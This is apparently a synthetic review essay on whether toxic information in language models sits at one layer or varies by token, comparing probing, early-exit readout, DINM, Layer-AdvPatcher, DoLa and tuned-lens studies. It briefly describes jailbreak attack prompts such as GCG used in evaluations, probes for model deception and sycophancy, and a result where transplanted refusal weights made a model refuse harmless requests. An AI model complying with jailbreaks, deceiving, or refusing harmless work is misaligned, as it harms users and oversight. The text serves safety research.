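# Whether toxic information appears at different depths for different tokens, and whether layer-level safety localisation is too coarse

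## What does it mean to say that toxic information is at a layer?

Detoxification methods try to keep a language model from producing abusive or dangerous text. Some compare the model's internal states for a safe and an unsafe response, pick the one layer where they differ most, and edit that "toxic layer". Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) objected in *DSCD* that toxic information does not always appear in the same layer, and proposed locating it separately for each token (a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes as a unit).

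"Toxic information is at layer 12" can mean several things, and one of them can be true of a model while the others are false. We need to specify which one we mean before we can settle whether toxic information appears at different depths for different tokens.

### The grid of tokens and layers

Text enters a model as tokens. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four of them, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026), which presents a browser tool for looking inside models. The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends it through a stack of layers that each change the vector a little. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state. The hidden states form a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer, and a hidden state's depth is how far along its row it lies.

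Layers change a vector by adding to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, write the step, with a rescaling operation left out, as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ. Attn is attention, which brings in information from other rows, and h′_ℓ is the state after attention's output has been added. MLP is a small network that works on each row separately. The hidden state h_ℓ is the original token vector plus everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added, so what layer 5 added can still be present at layer 25.

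Attention lets a row draw only on itself and the rows above it. Text generation therefore has two phases, which *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes from an engineering perspective. In prefill, the model processes the prompt in one or a few passes and stores what later tokens will need from it. In decoding, it produces the answer one token per step, and each step draws on all the rows so far. In a 32-layer model, a 20-token prompt fills 640 cells, and each answer token the model then processes adds a row of 32 without changing the first 640.

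Prefill and decoding may also differ in how much they matter for safety. *SafeDepth* (2026) tested models that let individual tokens skip layers to save computation, and found that restoring the skipped layers during prefill lowered the rate of unsafe responses more consistently than restoring them during decoding.

The model predicts each token from the row of the token before it. In "You complete idiot", the cells that produce "idiot" are in the row of "complete". The model computes the row of "idiot" only once that word is in the text, and uses it to predict what follows. "The layer for this token" can therefore refer to the row where the model predicts the word or to the row where it reads the word as input, and a study that examines only one may miss what happens in the other.

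### Three meanings of "at a layer"

Saying that toxicity is at layer 12 may mean that a probe can detect it there. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states. Researchers run labelled texts through the model, keep the hidden states from one layer, and fit a weight to each number in the hidden-state vector so that the weighted sum separates toxic texts from the rest. They repeat this at every layer and plot the probes' accuracy, which peaks at the layer where toxicity is easiest to detect.

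The claim that toxic information is at layer 12 may also mean that the layer itself adds this information to the hidden state, rather than just passing on what earlier layers put there. Or it may be a causal claim that changing the hidden state at layer 12, or switching the layer off, changes the output. Researchers often test this by steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states during generation and seeing whether the behaviour shifts.

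Suppose a hypothetical ten-layer model is about to generate an insult. Layer 4 adds a signal for "insult". Layer 7 removes unrelated information that overlapped with the signal, so a probe detects the signal best just after layer 7, although layer 7 added no information about insults. Layer 9 uses the signal to raise the probability of a rude word. Switching off layer 9 removes the insult, but switching off layer 4 has no effect, because layer 5 supplies the same signal whenever it is missing. The toxic layer is therefore 4 if we mean where the signal enters, 7 if we mean where a probe reads it best, and 9 if we test by switching layers off one at a time.

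Real models present the same difficulties. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe can pick up information that no later layer uses, and that a flexible enough probe can score well by fitting noise. One safeguard is a control task, in which researchers train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene, for instance by deleting the probe's direction from the hidden state. Even then, an unchanged output does not prove that the information was unused, since the model may hold a second copy.

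*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) measures both reading and steering in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. It covers deception, awareness that a situation is high-stakes, and sycophancy, which is deferring to a user's stated belief instead of giving the accurate answer.

| Behaviour | Layer where a probe reads it best | Layers where steering works best |
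|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| High stakes | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

For high stakes and sycophancy, steering worked best nine or ten layers earlier than the probe did. However, the "best" layer can be only marginally better than others. For deception, the probe scored at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, and Bajwa and Poesio chose the earliest of the top scorers. They also measured steering narrowly, by how far the added vector moved the model's yes-or-no verdict on whether a transcript showed the behaviour. In most of their tests on unfamiliar data, steering changed little in the text the model went on to write. Even in the causal sense, then, we need to distinguish layers that change a model's judgement from layers that change its conduct.

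Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, report a similar gap for emotion in three models that handle text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which has 28 layers, their probe did best at layer 27. Adding a "joy" vector there raised the measured joy of the model's text by 0.02, the same as a random vector. Adding joy vectors at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised it by 0.55. Wang and colleagues emphasise the resulting ratio of about 26 to 1, but it compares four layers with one. Steering at layer 18 alone raised joy by 0.15, with a margin of error that just reaches zero, so the ratio for a single layer is nearer seven and quite uncertain. In all three models, the best steering depth was between 48% and 74% of the way up the layers. Bajwa and Poesio's steering layers are all in the lower half, so that range probably does not carry over to other models and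 other properties.

For harmful requests, too, the layers where information can be read can differ from the layers that affect the output. *SafeDepth* reports cases in which harmful intent was already detectable at earlier layers, but running or skipping a single later layer still changed whether the final response was safe.

### Early-exit readout and Jensen-Shannon divergence

Probes need labelled examples. Early-exit readout, which interpretability researchers call the logit lens, does without them. At the top of the stack a model has an output head, which turns the last hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Early-exit readout applies that same head to a lower layer. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, a method for making models more factual, write it as

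q_j(x_t | x_<t) = softmax(φ(h_t^(j)))

where φ is the output head, j the layer, and softmax the function that turns raw scores into probabilities that sum to one. The result is the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer j. This works as well as it does because each layer only adds to a running total, so that hidden states evolve gradually on the way to the last one.

This readout does not always work well, because the head learned to read the last layer and lower layers may arrange their information differently. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the readout's top prediction is often just the input token in more than half of the layers. The paper's tuned lens fits a correction for each layer. Barez and colleagues caution that the correction pulls intermediate layers towards the final answer and can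 hide the steps in between.

The readout also does not show how a hidden state will affect the model's output. Lincroft and colleagues took the layer-20 state at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, where the readout ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. When they copied that state over the corresponding cell for "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". Because the readout lists candidates for the next token, it can reveal a coming slur, but for a polite request for help with a poisoning, it may rank ordinary words highest at every layer.

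To compare the predictions of two layers, researchers need a measure of distance between probability distributions. The usual choice in this literature is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, or JSD. For distributions P and Q, take their average M = (P + Q)/2, and then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/M(x))

KL is the average log-ratio between a distribution and the midpoint. Suppose the vocabulary has three words, and the text so far is "He is a complete". An early layer gives "stranger" 0.7, "mystery" 0.2 and "idiot" 0.1. The last layer gives them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The midpoint is (0.45, 0.2, 0.35), and

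KL(P‖M) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.45) + 0 + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.35) ≈ 0.309 − 0.125 = 0.184

KL(Q‖M) = 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0 + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.35) ≈ −0.162 + 0.323 = 0.161

Half of each gives a JSD of about 0.173 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). JSD is symmetric, is zero for identical distributions, and cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.693.

If we replace "idiot" with "gentleman" and keep the probabilities the same, the JSD is still 0.173. JSD measures how much probability has moved, regardless of which words it moved between, so a large JSD between two layers is not by itself a sign that either layer is toxic.

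### Toxic wording, harmful intent and refusal

"Toxic" often covers toxic wording, harmful intent and refusal, which can occur separately. Toxic wording is abusive or offensive language, a property of the text. Harmful intent is a property of a request, and a person can express it politely. A student who asks what a slur in an old novel means uses toxic wording without harmful intent. Refusal is something the model does, and it is distinct from recognising that a request is harmful.

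*Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes harmful requests from unsafe responses. In one example, a user asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, and the model declined. A probe for harmful requests correctly gave the prompt a high score, 0.998, and a probe for unsafe responses correctly gave it a low one, 0.069. The response probe was applied only to the last prompt token, before the model had written anything. Over the whole test set, it predicted the safety of Llama's replies, as labelled by other models, with a score of 0.983. The grid therefore already contains a good deal of information about the coming answer when prefill ends.

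*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares two rows of the grid, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes later because chat models add formatting tokens after the instruction. At the end of the instruction, the hidden states of harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the end of the prompt, the states clustered by whether the model would refuse. Zhao and colleagues then steered the model while asking it whether a harmless request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", whereas steering along the refusal direction mostly left the "No" unchanged.

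The layers can also be far apart. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages with 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. The cases the model refused and those it complied with differed most at layer 9 along the direction that distinguishes harmful from benign prompts. Adding that direction at every decoding step turned compliance with harmful prompts into refusal in 93% of cases at layer 8, but in only 29% at layer 14. The component that contributed most to refusal was in layer 18. Someone could use these results to call layer 8, 9 or 18 the model's "safety layer". The layers differ partly because the signal at layer 9 concerns harm, while the contribution at layer 18 concerns refusal.

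### Variation between tokens, inputs and kinds of harm

Dong and colleagues' objection is about variation between tokens, meaning that the best layer changes from token to token within one response. Variation between inputs means that two prompts or responses, each taken as a whole, have different best layers. Variation between categories means that the best layer for hate speech, say, differs on average from the best layer for weapons advice.

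The depth of toxic information can vary between responses without varying between tokens within a response, and vice versa. Suppose that every token of one response is most toxic at layer 12 and every token of another at layer 20. A method that picks one layer per response can then be right for every token, so choosing layers token by token would gain nothing. Now suppose that in both responses half the tokens peak at layer 10 and half at layer 20. Both responses average 15, so comparing their averages shows no difference, but layer 15 is wrong for every token.

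Much of the evidence that seems to bear on tokens instead compares behaviours, risk categories or kinds of information. Layers 12, 20 and 19 in Bajwa and Poesio's experiment are for different behaviours, and the probes also read very different amounts of text, with a median of six tokens for deception and 58 for high stakes. Zhao and colleagues write in their post on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the harmfulness direction may vary between risk categories, while the refusal direction is more consistent. A direction is the way a vector points within a layer, so it could vary between categories even if they all peaked at the same depth. Zhao and colleagues also compare the end of the instruction with the end of the prompt. That comparison does concern tokens, but it shows that different token positions hold different information, which leaves open whether one kind of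 information sits at different depths at different positions.

Dong and colleagues cite *DoLa* for the claim that toxic information moves between layers. In that paper, Chuang and colleagues compared early-exit readouts while a model answered a factual question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, and observed that the way a prediction evolves "seems to vary token by token". They measured how late each next-word prediction settled, not toxicity.

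## How do researchers find one toxic layer for a whole response?

The practice of picking one toxic layer goes back to DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring), which Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024). Knowledge editing changes a small share of a model's weights to alter one thing the model does while leaving its other behaviour unchanged. Researchers first used it for facts, such as replacing an outdated head of state. DINM applies it to harmful answers, so it needs a rule for choosing which weights to change.

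### DINM step by step

DINM starts from a single harmful prompt and two responses to it. The unsafe response gives the user what they asked for, and the safe one is typically a refusal. The model processes both, which yields a grid of hidden states for each. DINM then computes, at every layer, the distance between the safe and the unsafe states, and the layer with the largest distance becomes the toxic layer:

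ℓ_toxic = argmax_ℓ ‖h_ℓ(safe) − h_ℓ(unsafe)‖

The double bars denote the length of a vector, and argmax gives the layer ℓ where that length is greatest. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a 32-layer chat model from Meta, the rule selected layer 29.

A refusal may run to ten tokens and a harmful answer to two hundred, and the two share few words, so researchers need a way to line them up before subtracting one from the other. Padding the shorter response and subtracting position by position would compare unrelated words, such as the third word of an apology and the third word of a recipe, and would count the padding as a difference. Averaging each response's states first avoids that mismatch but discards word order. Comparing only the last tokens makes the result depend on how each response ends. All three methods give each layer one number for the whole response, so differences between tokens are lost before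 the layers are compared. Dong and colleagues objected to this practice, which is called sequence-level localisation.

After finding the toxic layer, DINM edits only that layer's MLP. The MLP multiplies the hidden state by one weight matrix, applies a simple function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Editing researchers often treat the first matrix as a detector of patterns in the text, and the second as the store of what the layer adds to the hidden state in response. DINM changes only the second matrix, which holds about 45 million weights in LLaMA2-7B-Chat, or 0.7% of the model.

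A few training steps on the one example adjust these weights to reduce a loss with two terms:

L = c · L_edit + L_keep

L_edit is −log P(safe response | harmful prompt), which falls as the model gives the safe response a higher probability. L_keep is the KL divergence between the edited and original models' predictions on ordinary text, so it grows if the edit disturbs unrelated answers. c sets the balance between the two losses. With L_edit alone, the easiest solution might be a model that refuses everything.

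### SafeEdit and DINM's results

To test such edits, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called SafeEdit, which covers nine categories of unsafe content, including offensiveness, bias, physical harm and illegal activities. Each test item puts a harmful question inside an attack prompt, which is text designed to get past a model's safety training. After an edit based on one item, SafeEdit measures how often the model responds safely to four kinds of input not used in the edit. The average of these four rates is the "generalised defence" score.

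| Input after the edit | LLaMA2-7B-Chat, before → after | Mistral-7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Same question, no attack prompt | 84.30 → 95.58% | 50.00 → 99.19% |
| Same question, other attack prompts | 22.00 → 77.28% | 47.22 → 95.00% |
| Other questions, same attack prompt | 46.59 → 96.55% | 43.26 → 99.56% |
| Other questions, other attack prompts | 21.15 → 77.54% | 48.70 → 93.59% |
| Average | 43.51 → 86.74% | 47.30 → 96.84% |

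Before the edit, LLaMA2-7B-Chat already handled most undisguised harmful questions safely, and its average was low because of the attack prompts. After the edit, it was still weakest on unfamiliar attack prompts, answering about 77% of them safely. Still, the effect of editing one matrix with one example generalised well to questions from the other categories.

The edit made both models somewhat worse at general tasks. Accuracy in question answering fell by about two points on LLaMA2-7B-Chat and nearly four on Mistral-7B. Summarisation scores fell by about two points on LLaMA2-7B-Chat and three on Mistral-7B, which lost a fifth of its original score of about 16. Both models' text also became less fluent. Wang and colleagues call the impact on general performance limited, which is fair for LLaMA2-7B-Chat but slightly understates the loss on Mistral-7B.

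A successful edit at layer 29 does not establish that toxicity is located there, because training a different layer on the same safe response might also work. Comparing it with an edit to a random layer gives better evidence, and in DINM's ablations the random-layer edit gave a weaker defence.

### Why the largest distance tends to be late

The distance between two vectors depends on the angle between them and on how long they are. If both have length r and the angle is θ, the distance is

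d = 2r sin(θ/2)

Suppose that at an early layer the safe and unsafe states have length 10 and point 60° apart. Their distance is 2 × 10 × sin 30° = 10. At a late layer the states have length 60 and point only 20° apart, so their distance is 2 × 60 × sin 10° ≈ 20.8. DINM's rule would pick the late layer, although the states point in much more similar directions there. With these lengths, it would pick the late layer whenever the angle there was above about 9.6°.

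Hidden states tend to get longer with depth because each layer adds a vector to the running total described in the previous section. If these vectors all have length a and point in unrelated directions, their squared lengths add up, so the state's length after ℓ layers is roughly a√ℓ. A state at layer 29 would then be about 2.7 times as long as one at layer 4. Measured growth can be faster. In *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) found that lengths in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, grew by about 4.5% per layer, which triples them in 25 layers.

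A rescaling step largely removes a hidden state's length before a layer uses it, so the layer's computation depends mostly on the vector's direction. This makes it hard to justify the raw distance on the grounds that longer vectors matter more to the model. Comparing angles would be closer to what later layers can use.

Because each layer adds to a running total, DINM's rule can also select a layer that contributed little to the difference, and comparing angles does not solve this. Suppose the safe and unsafe states are identical up to layer 4, layer 5 adds a difference of length 8, and each of the 27 layers above adds another 0.5 in the same direction. The distance is then 8 at layer 5 and 21.5 at layer 32. DINM's rule selects layer 32, even though layer 5 added 16 times as much as any later layer. Choosing the layer with the largest increase over the previous one would select layer 5.

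The two responses also differ in many ways besides toxicity, including tone and vocabulary, and a refusal seldom discusses the subject at all. A simple control would be to run DINM's rule on two harmless responses, such as a recipe and a weather report. If their distance also peaked at layer 29, that would suggest any two texts are furthest apart at that layer. Layer 29 may still be the right choice, since the angle might peak there as well, but the largest distance is weak evidence for it.

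### Layer-AdvPatcher and the word "sure"

Ouyang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch*, looked for toxic layers without comparing two responses. Their method, Layer-AdvPatcher, relies on an observation about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safety training should prevent. When a jailbreak works, the answer often opens with a word of agreement such as "Sure", and harmful content follows. Ouyang and colleagues made a list of such words and used early-exit readout to see how probable each layer makes them. The toxic score of layer ℓ is

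S(ℓ) = (1/N) Σ_j Σ_t P_ℓ(t | X_j)

where X_1 to X_N are harmful prompts, t runs over the words of agreement, and P_ℓ is the readout at layer ℓ.

The scores generally rose with depth, spiking at layer 28 in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and across layers 21–24 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, counting from 0. DINM also points to the upper part of the stack, but this agreement does not necessarily support it. The score measures whether a layer favours agreeing to the request, so it would also be high for a cake recipe, where "sure" is a natural opening. The harmfulness comes entirely from the choice of prompts. The readout also has a depth bias, because the output head can decode lower layers incorrectly. A decision to comply could therefore exist well before "sure" becomes visible.

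After identifying a toxic layer, Layer-AdvPatcher trains that layer to produce more harmful text, then uses the text for unlearning. Unlearning lowers the probability of the harmful responses, trains the model towards harmless outputs for the same prompts, and penalises changes on normal data. Ouyang and colleagues apply it to the most toxic layer and its neighbours because they thought one layer might not be enough.

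However, the layers they edited, 29–30 in Mistral and 30–31 in Llama 2, do not match the spikes well. A switch between counting layers from 0 and from 1 could explain the gap in Mistral, but Llama 2's spike at layers 21–24 is at least six layers below the edit.

The safety results are also mixed. On Mistral, the average harmfulness rating (out of 5) fell in four of five tests. For GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt, it fell from 3.88 to 3.22. Yet the share of successful attacks rose in four of the five tests, including from 41% to 59% for GCG. The edited model may have complied more often while giving less harmful answers. Changes on Llama 2 were mostly small, though one attack's success rate rose from 62% to 70%. Both models kept their general quality. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the spike in the toxic score is a good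 place to make a repair, especially on Llama 2, where the edit was not at the spike.

### Early and middle layers for refusal

Studies of refusal usually point to lower layers. An early example is LED, from *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing* (2024), which found several critical "safety layers" among a model's early layers. LED identifies toxic layers separately, and edits the safety layers and some additional ones so that the states reaching the toxic layers decode to a safe response. DINM instead edits the same layer it locates, the one where the safe and unsafe responses differ most.

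In *SoK*, a survey and experimental study of the causes of safety behaviour, Zhao, Li and Sun (2025) removed layers from LLaMA2-7B and found that refusal depends mainly on layers 2–12 and hardly at all on layers beyond 13.

Removing layers can damage a model in many ways at once. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, instead tried to add refusal to a model that lacked it. They used two pairs of models. The models in each pair had the same architecture, but only one had gone through the safety training in question. They copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into its partner and counted how many harmful requests the hybrid refused. They tested up to 30 requests from each of three benchmarks, using only requests that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered.

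Copying all the MLP weights produced many more refusals than copying all the attention weights. In the pair built on Qwen, which has 28 layers, the MLP hybrid refused 19, 17 and 27 of the 30 requests from each of the three benchmarks, and the attention hybrid refused 5, 2 and 10. In the pair built on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the MLP hybrid refused 21, 4 and 17, and the attention hybrid refused 5, 0 and 0. Zong and colleagues then divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and added one block at a time, each time choosing the block that added the most refusals. They ran this search once for each pair and benchmark, and layers 8–11 were the first block added in all six runs.

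The two model families agree closely, with the best starting block about a third of the way up the stack, but other results in the same work make the location less clear. In five of the six searches, adding more safety-trained blocks sometimes reduced refusal. When Zong and colleagues copied both MLP and attention weights for half of the Qwen-based model, the upper half did at least as well as the lower half on all three benchmarks, with 9, 11 and 18 refusals against 8, 11 and 10. In the Llama pair, the lower half did better on two benchmarks and tied on the third, while none of the tested groups of five consecutive layers produced more than one refusal in 30. Layers 8–11 are therefore the best place to start, but refusal also depends on how layers combine, which a ranking of single blocks cannot show.

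Copying refusal also carried over some refusal of harmless requests. The MLP hybrid in the Qwen pair refused 11 of 30 such requests, while the attention hybrid refused none. A method that edits the "refusal layers" could easily make a model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless.

Researchers can also choose the layers where a probe best tells harmful prompts from harmless ones. In *UpSafe°C*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe at each layer on the state of the last token, and ranked the layers by the probe's error on held-out prompts. They called the layers with the lowest error "safety-critical". They added copies of the existing MLP to each of these layers, trained the copies on harmful prompts, and trained a small router to favour the copies for harmful inputs and the original MLP for harmless ones. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of jailbreak prompts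 that led to a sufficiently safe response rose from 65% to 91%, compared with 78% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Because the method also uses extra MLPs, routing and two-stage training, its advantage cannot be attributed to the choice of layers alone.

### How much do these findings disagree?

Put side by side, the selected layers look incompatible.

| Study | Model | What the study measured | Layers |
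|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Distance between a safe and an unsafe response | 29 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Early-exit probability of words of agreement | 21–24 |
| Zhao, Li and Sun | LLaMA2-7B | Loss of refusal after removing layers | 2–12 |
| Zong and colleagues | Two pairs, Qwen-based and Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal gained by copying MLP weights | 8–11 first |

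The top three rows all concern the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, so differences between model families cannot explain why one study identifies layer 29 and another layers 2–12. Most of the gap probably comes from the measurements. Distance accumulates and grows with the length of the vectors, which favours late layers, and early-exit readout favours them too. Removing layers favours early ones, because every later layer depends on their output and damage near the bottom can spread through the whole stack. Zhao, Li and Sun also shifted the hidden states of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones instead of removing layers, and the contrast between depths shrank. A shift confined to late layers overcame refusal about four-fifths as often as one confined to early layers.

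DINM could therefore work at layer 29 even if that layer contributes almost nothing to refusal in the original model, because training can give a layer a new function. If layers 2–12 normally detect a harmful request and an attack prompt defeats that detection, DINM can still train layer 29 to push the output towards a refusal. Success at a layer shows that intervening there can work, but it doesn't show that the toxic information was there.

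Studies would still disagree somewhat if they all measured refusal the same way, because producing toxic text is separate from refusing a request. *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models* (2025) examined toxic text that GPT-2-XL generates in response to innocuous-seeming prompts, and found evidence that the responsible "toxic memories" are in the early MLP layers. Editing them reduced toxic generation from 62.86% to 28.61%, but it also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 78 to 106. DINM, by contrast, places toxic content near the top layers. However, GPT-2-XL is a much older model that never learned to refuse, so there is no reason to expect its layers to match those of a safety-trained chat model.

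All of these methods also combine or discard information about tokens and inputs before selecting a layer. Layer-AdvPatcher's score covers only the prediction of the answer's first word and is averaged over many prompts. Llama 2's broad spike at layers 21–24 could therefore come from prompts that peak at different layers within that band, some at 21 and others at 24. Sun and colleagues' probes use a single token position. DINM uses whole responses but reduces each layer to one distance. These methods could give the same results for a model in which every toxic token peaked at a different depth as for one in which they all peaked together.

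## Does the depth at which a model settles on a word differ between words?

Dong and colleagues base their token-level claim on *DoLa*, in which Chuang and colleagues compare a model's prediction at its last layer with the one it would have made at an earlier layer.

### How DoLa picks a layer for each token

Chuang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" fits the sentence, and its probability stays similar at every layer. "Olympia" is correct, and its probability grows in the upper layers. DoLa therefore scores each word by how much its probability has grown between an early layer M and the last layer N:

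score(x) = log( q_N(x) / q_M(x) )

Suppose layer M gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.50 and "Olympia" 0.05, and the last layer gives them 0.45 and 0.35. A model that always outputs its most probable word would answer "Seattle". DoLa divides each word's final probability by its probability at layer M, which gives 0.9 for "Seattle" and 7 for "Olympia", so it answers "Olympia". A nonsense word that rose from one in a million to one in ten thousand would have a ratio of 100, so DoLa considers only words with at least a tenth of the top word's final probability.

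For each token, DoLa computes the JSD between each candidate layer's early-exit readout and the last layer's prediction, and chooses the layer with the largest value as M. The reasoning is that if a prediction changes a lot after layer M, the later layers have probably added knowledge that was missing at M.

The case for choosing again each time comes from a chart of LLaMA-7B, a 32-layer model, answering "Who was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, in which year?" The model wrote that Wole Soyinka was the first, in 1986. For each token of the answer, the chart shows the JSD between the last layer and every second layer below it. For function words such as "was", "the" and "in", and for phrases copied from the question such as "Nobel Prize", the JSD is very small from the middle layers onwards. For "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", it is still very high in the upper layers, so the model was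 changing its prediction almost until the last layer.

Chuang and colleagues also ran LLaMA-7B on about 3,250 examples from a dataset with labelled names, because a single answer is weak evidence. For each token, they recorded the layer whose readout was furthest from the final prediction.

| Layer furthest from the final prediction | Tokens in names | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before any layer has acted) | 36% | 76% |
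| 2–18 | 5% | 2% |
| 20–30 | 59% | 22% |

Names clearly behave differently from other tokens. But the layer with the highest JSD from the last layer is a poor guide to where a prediction settles, and the near-absence of middle layers from the table suggests a problem with the measure. JSD cannot exceed ln 2. If the last layer puts nearly all its probability on one word, an early layer scores close to that maximum whether it spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary or puts nearly all of it on a different word. Tiny differences can then determine which layer is selected, and the selection can jump from layer 0 to layer 30 without a comparable change in how the model processed the token.

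### Does choosing per token work better than a fixed layer?

Chuang and colleagues compared DoLa with a version that uses the same M for every token, with M chosen by validation score. They tested LLaMA models of four sizes on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), on picking the true continuation of a passage (FACTOR), on multi-step reasoning (StrategyQA) and on school maths (GSM8K).

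| Benchmark | Comparisons in which the per-token choice scored higher |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, three metrics | 5 of 12 |
| FACTOR, two subsets | 1 of 8 |
| StrategyQA | 4 of 4 |
| GSM8K | 3 of 4 |

The per-token choice won 13 of 28 comparisons, by at most 2.6 points. The fixed layer's largest lead was 7.9 points, on TruthfulQA with the smallest model. Chuang and colleagues still prefer the per-token version because it needs less tuning and the best fixed layer is unstable. For LLaMA-7B, the best fixed layer was layer 10 on one random tenth of the GSM8K training data and layer 2 on another. This is a good practical reason to choose the layer per token, but it is separate from the claim that each token has its own right layer.

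DoLa also restricts which layers it can choose from for each token. It uses validation data to select a range of layers for the whole task, then searches only within that range. For LLaMA-7B, the range was the upper half of the model on TruthfulQA and the lower half on the other three benchmarks. Some of DoLa's benefit may therefore come from adapting to the task.

Choosing M at random for each token lowered the FACTOR scores of the three larger models, in one case by almost eight points, but slightly raised the smallest model's score. So the choice of layer matters, at least in larger models. These experiments give much weaker evidence that the choice has to change from token to token.

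### From "less factual" to "toxic"

Dong and colleagues cite *DoLa* as pointing out that "toxic information does not always appear in the same layer". They appear to draw on its passage about choosing M. There, Chuang and colleagues want M to be a layer with "plausible but less factual" information, and add that the right layer "may not always stay" the same. The two statements are nearly the same, except that "toxic" has replaced "plausible but less factual".

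Factuality and toxicity are different properties. "Seattle" is a false but plausible answer to the question about Washington's capital, and it is not toxic. Correct instructions for making a poison are factual and harmful. *DoLa* does not measure toxicity. Its experiments cover factual accuracy, reasoning, maths and the quality of chatbot answers, and it lists its focus on factuality as its first limitation. Elsewhere in their paper, Dong and colleagues correctly describe DoLa as a method against hallucination, which means stating falsehoods as if they were facts.

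Their experiments do not supply the missing evidence either, because their method uses the same toxic layer for a whole response and varies other layers from token to token. The claim could still be true, but *DoLa* supports it only by analogy, and the strength of that analogy depends on why some words settle later than others.

### What a trained lens corrects

DoLa's chart relies on the plain early-exit readout, which is least reliable in the layers where function words seem to settle. Early exit leaves out everything that the remaining layers would have added:

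final state = h_ℓ + (additions from the layers after ℓ)

If those layers add something similar on almost every input, leaving it out skews all the early readouts in the same direction. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* measures this bias by averaging the readout's predictions over many texts and comparing them with the model's average final predictions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the average final predictions of a small Pythia model and a much larger one differed by 0.0068 bits. The other problem is that lower layers may arrange their information differently from the last layer.

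The tuned lens deals with both problems by transforming the hidden state before the head reads it:

TunedLens_ℓ(h) = head(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ)

The vector b_ℓ approximates the average of what the later layers would add, and the matrix A_ℓ converts the layer's directions into those of the last layer. Researchers fit both to make the readout match the model's final predictions, which requires no labelled examples.

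This correction can reverse a conclusion about depth. The same work defines prediction depth as the number of layers after which the model's top prediction stops changing, and compares it with how late in training the model settled on its answer to each question. One would expect questions learned later to need more layers. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all 11 tasks tested with Pythia 12B, but with the plain readout it was negative on two. On one of those two, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the plain readout.

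*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) found that early layers remained the hardest to decode even with a full-size trained lens. It also repeats other researchers' warning that tuned lenses can "skip ahead" to the final answer, so a word can appear to settle earlier than it does.

### Which words settle early?

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to compare parts of speech. They gave four models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points, with 100,000 passages for each model and part of speech. For each passage, they found the earliest layer at which the model's final predicted word ranked first.

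In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first became the top-ranked prediction at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. Gupta and colleagues also stopped the model at layer 10 and took its top word. That word matched the final prediction almost twice as often when the final prediction was a function word or punctuation mark as when it was a content word. The pattern in DoLa's chart therefore also appears in a large sample and with a better readout.

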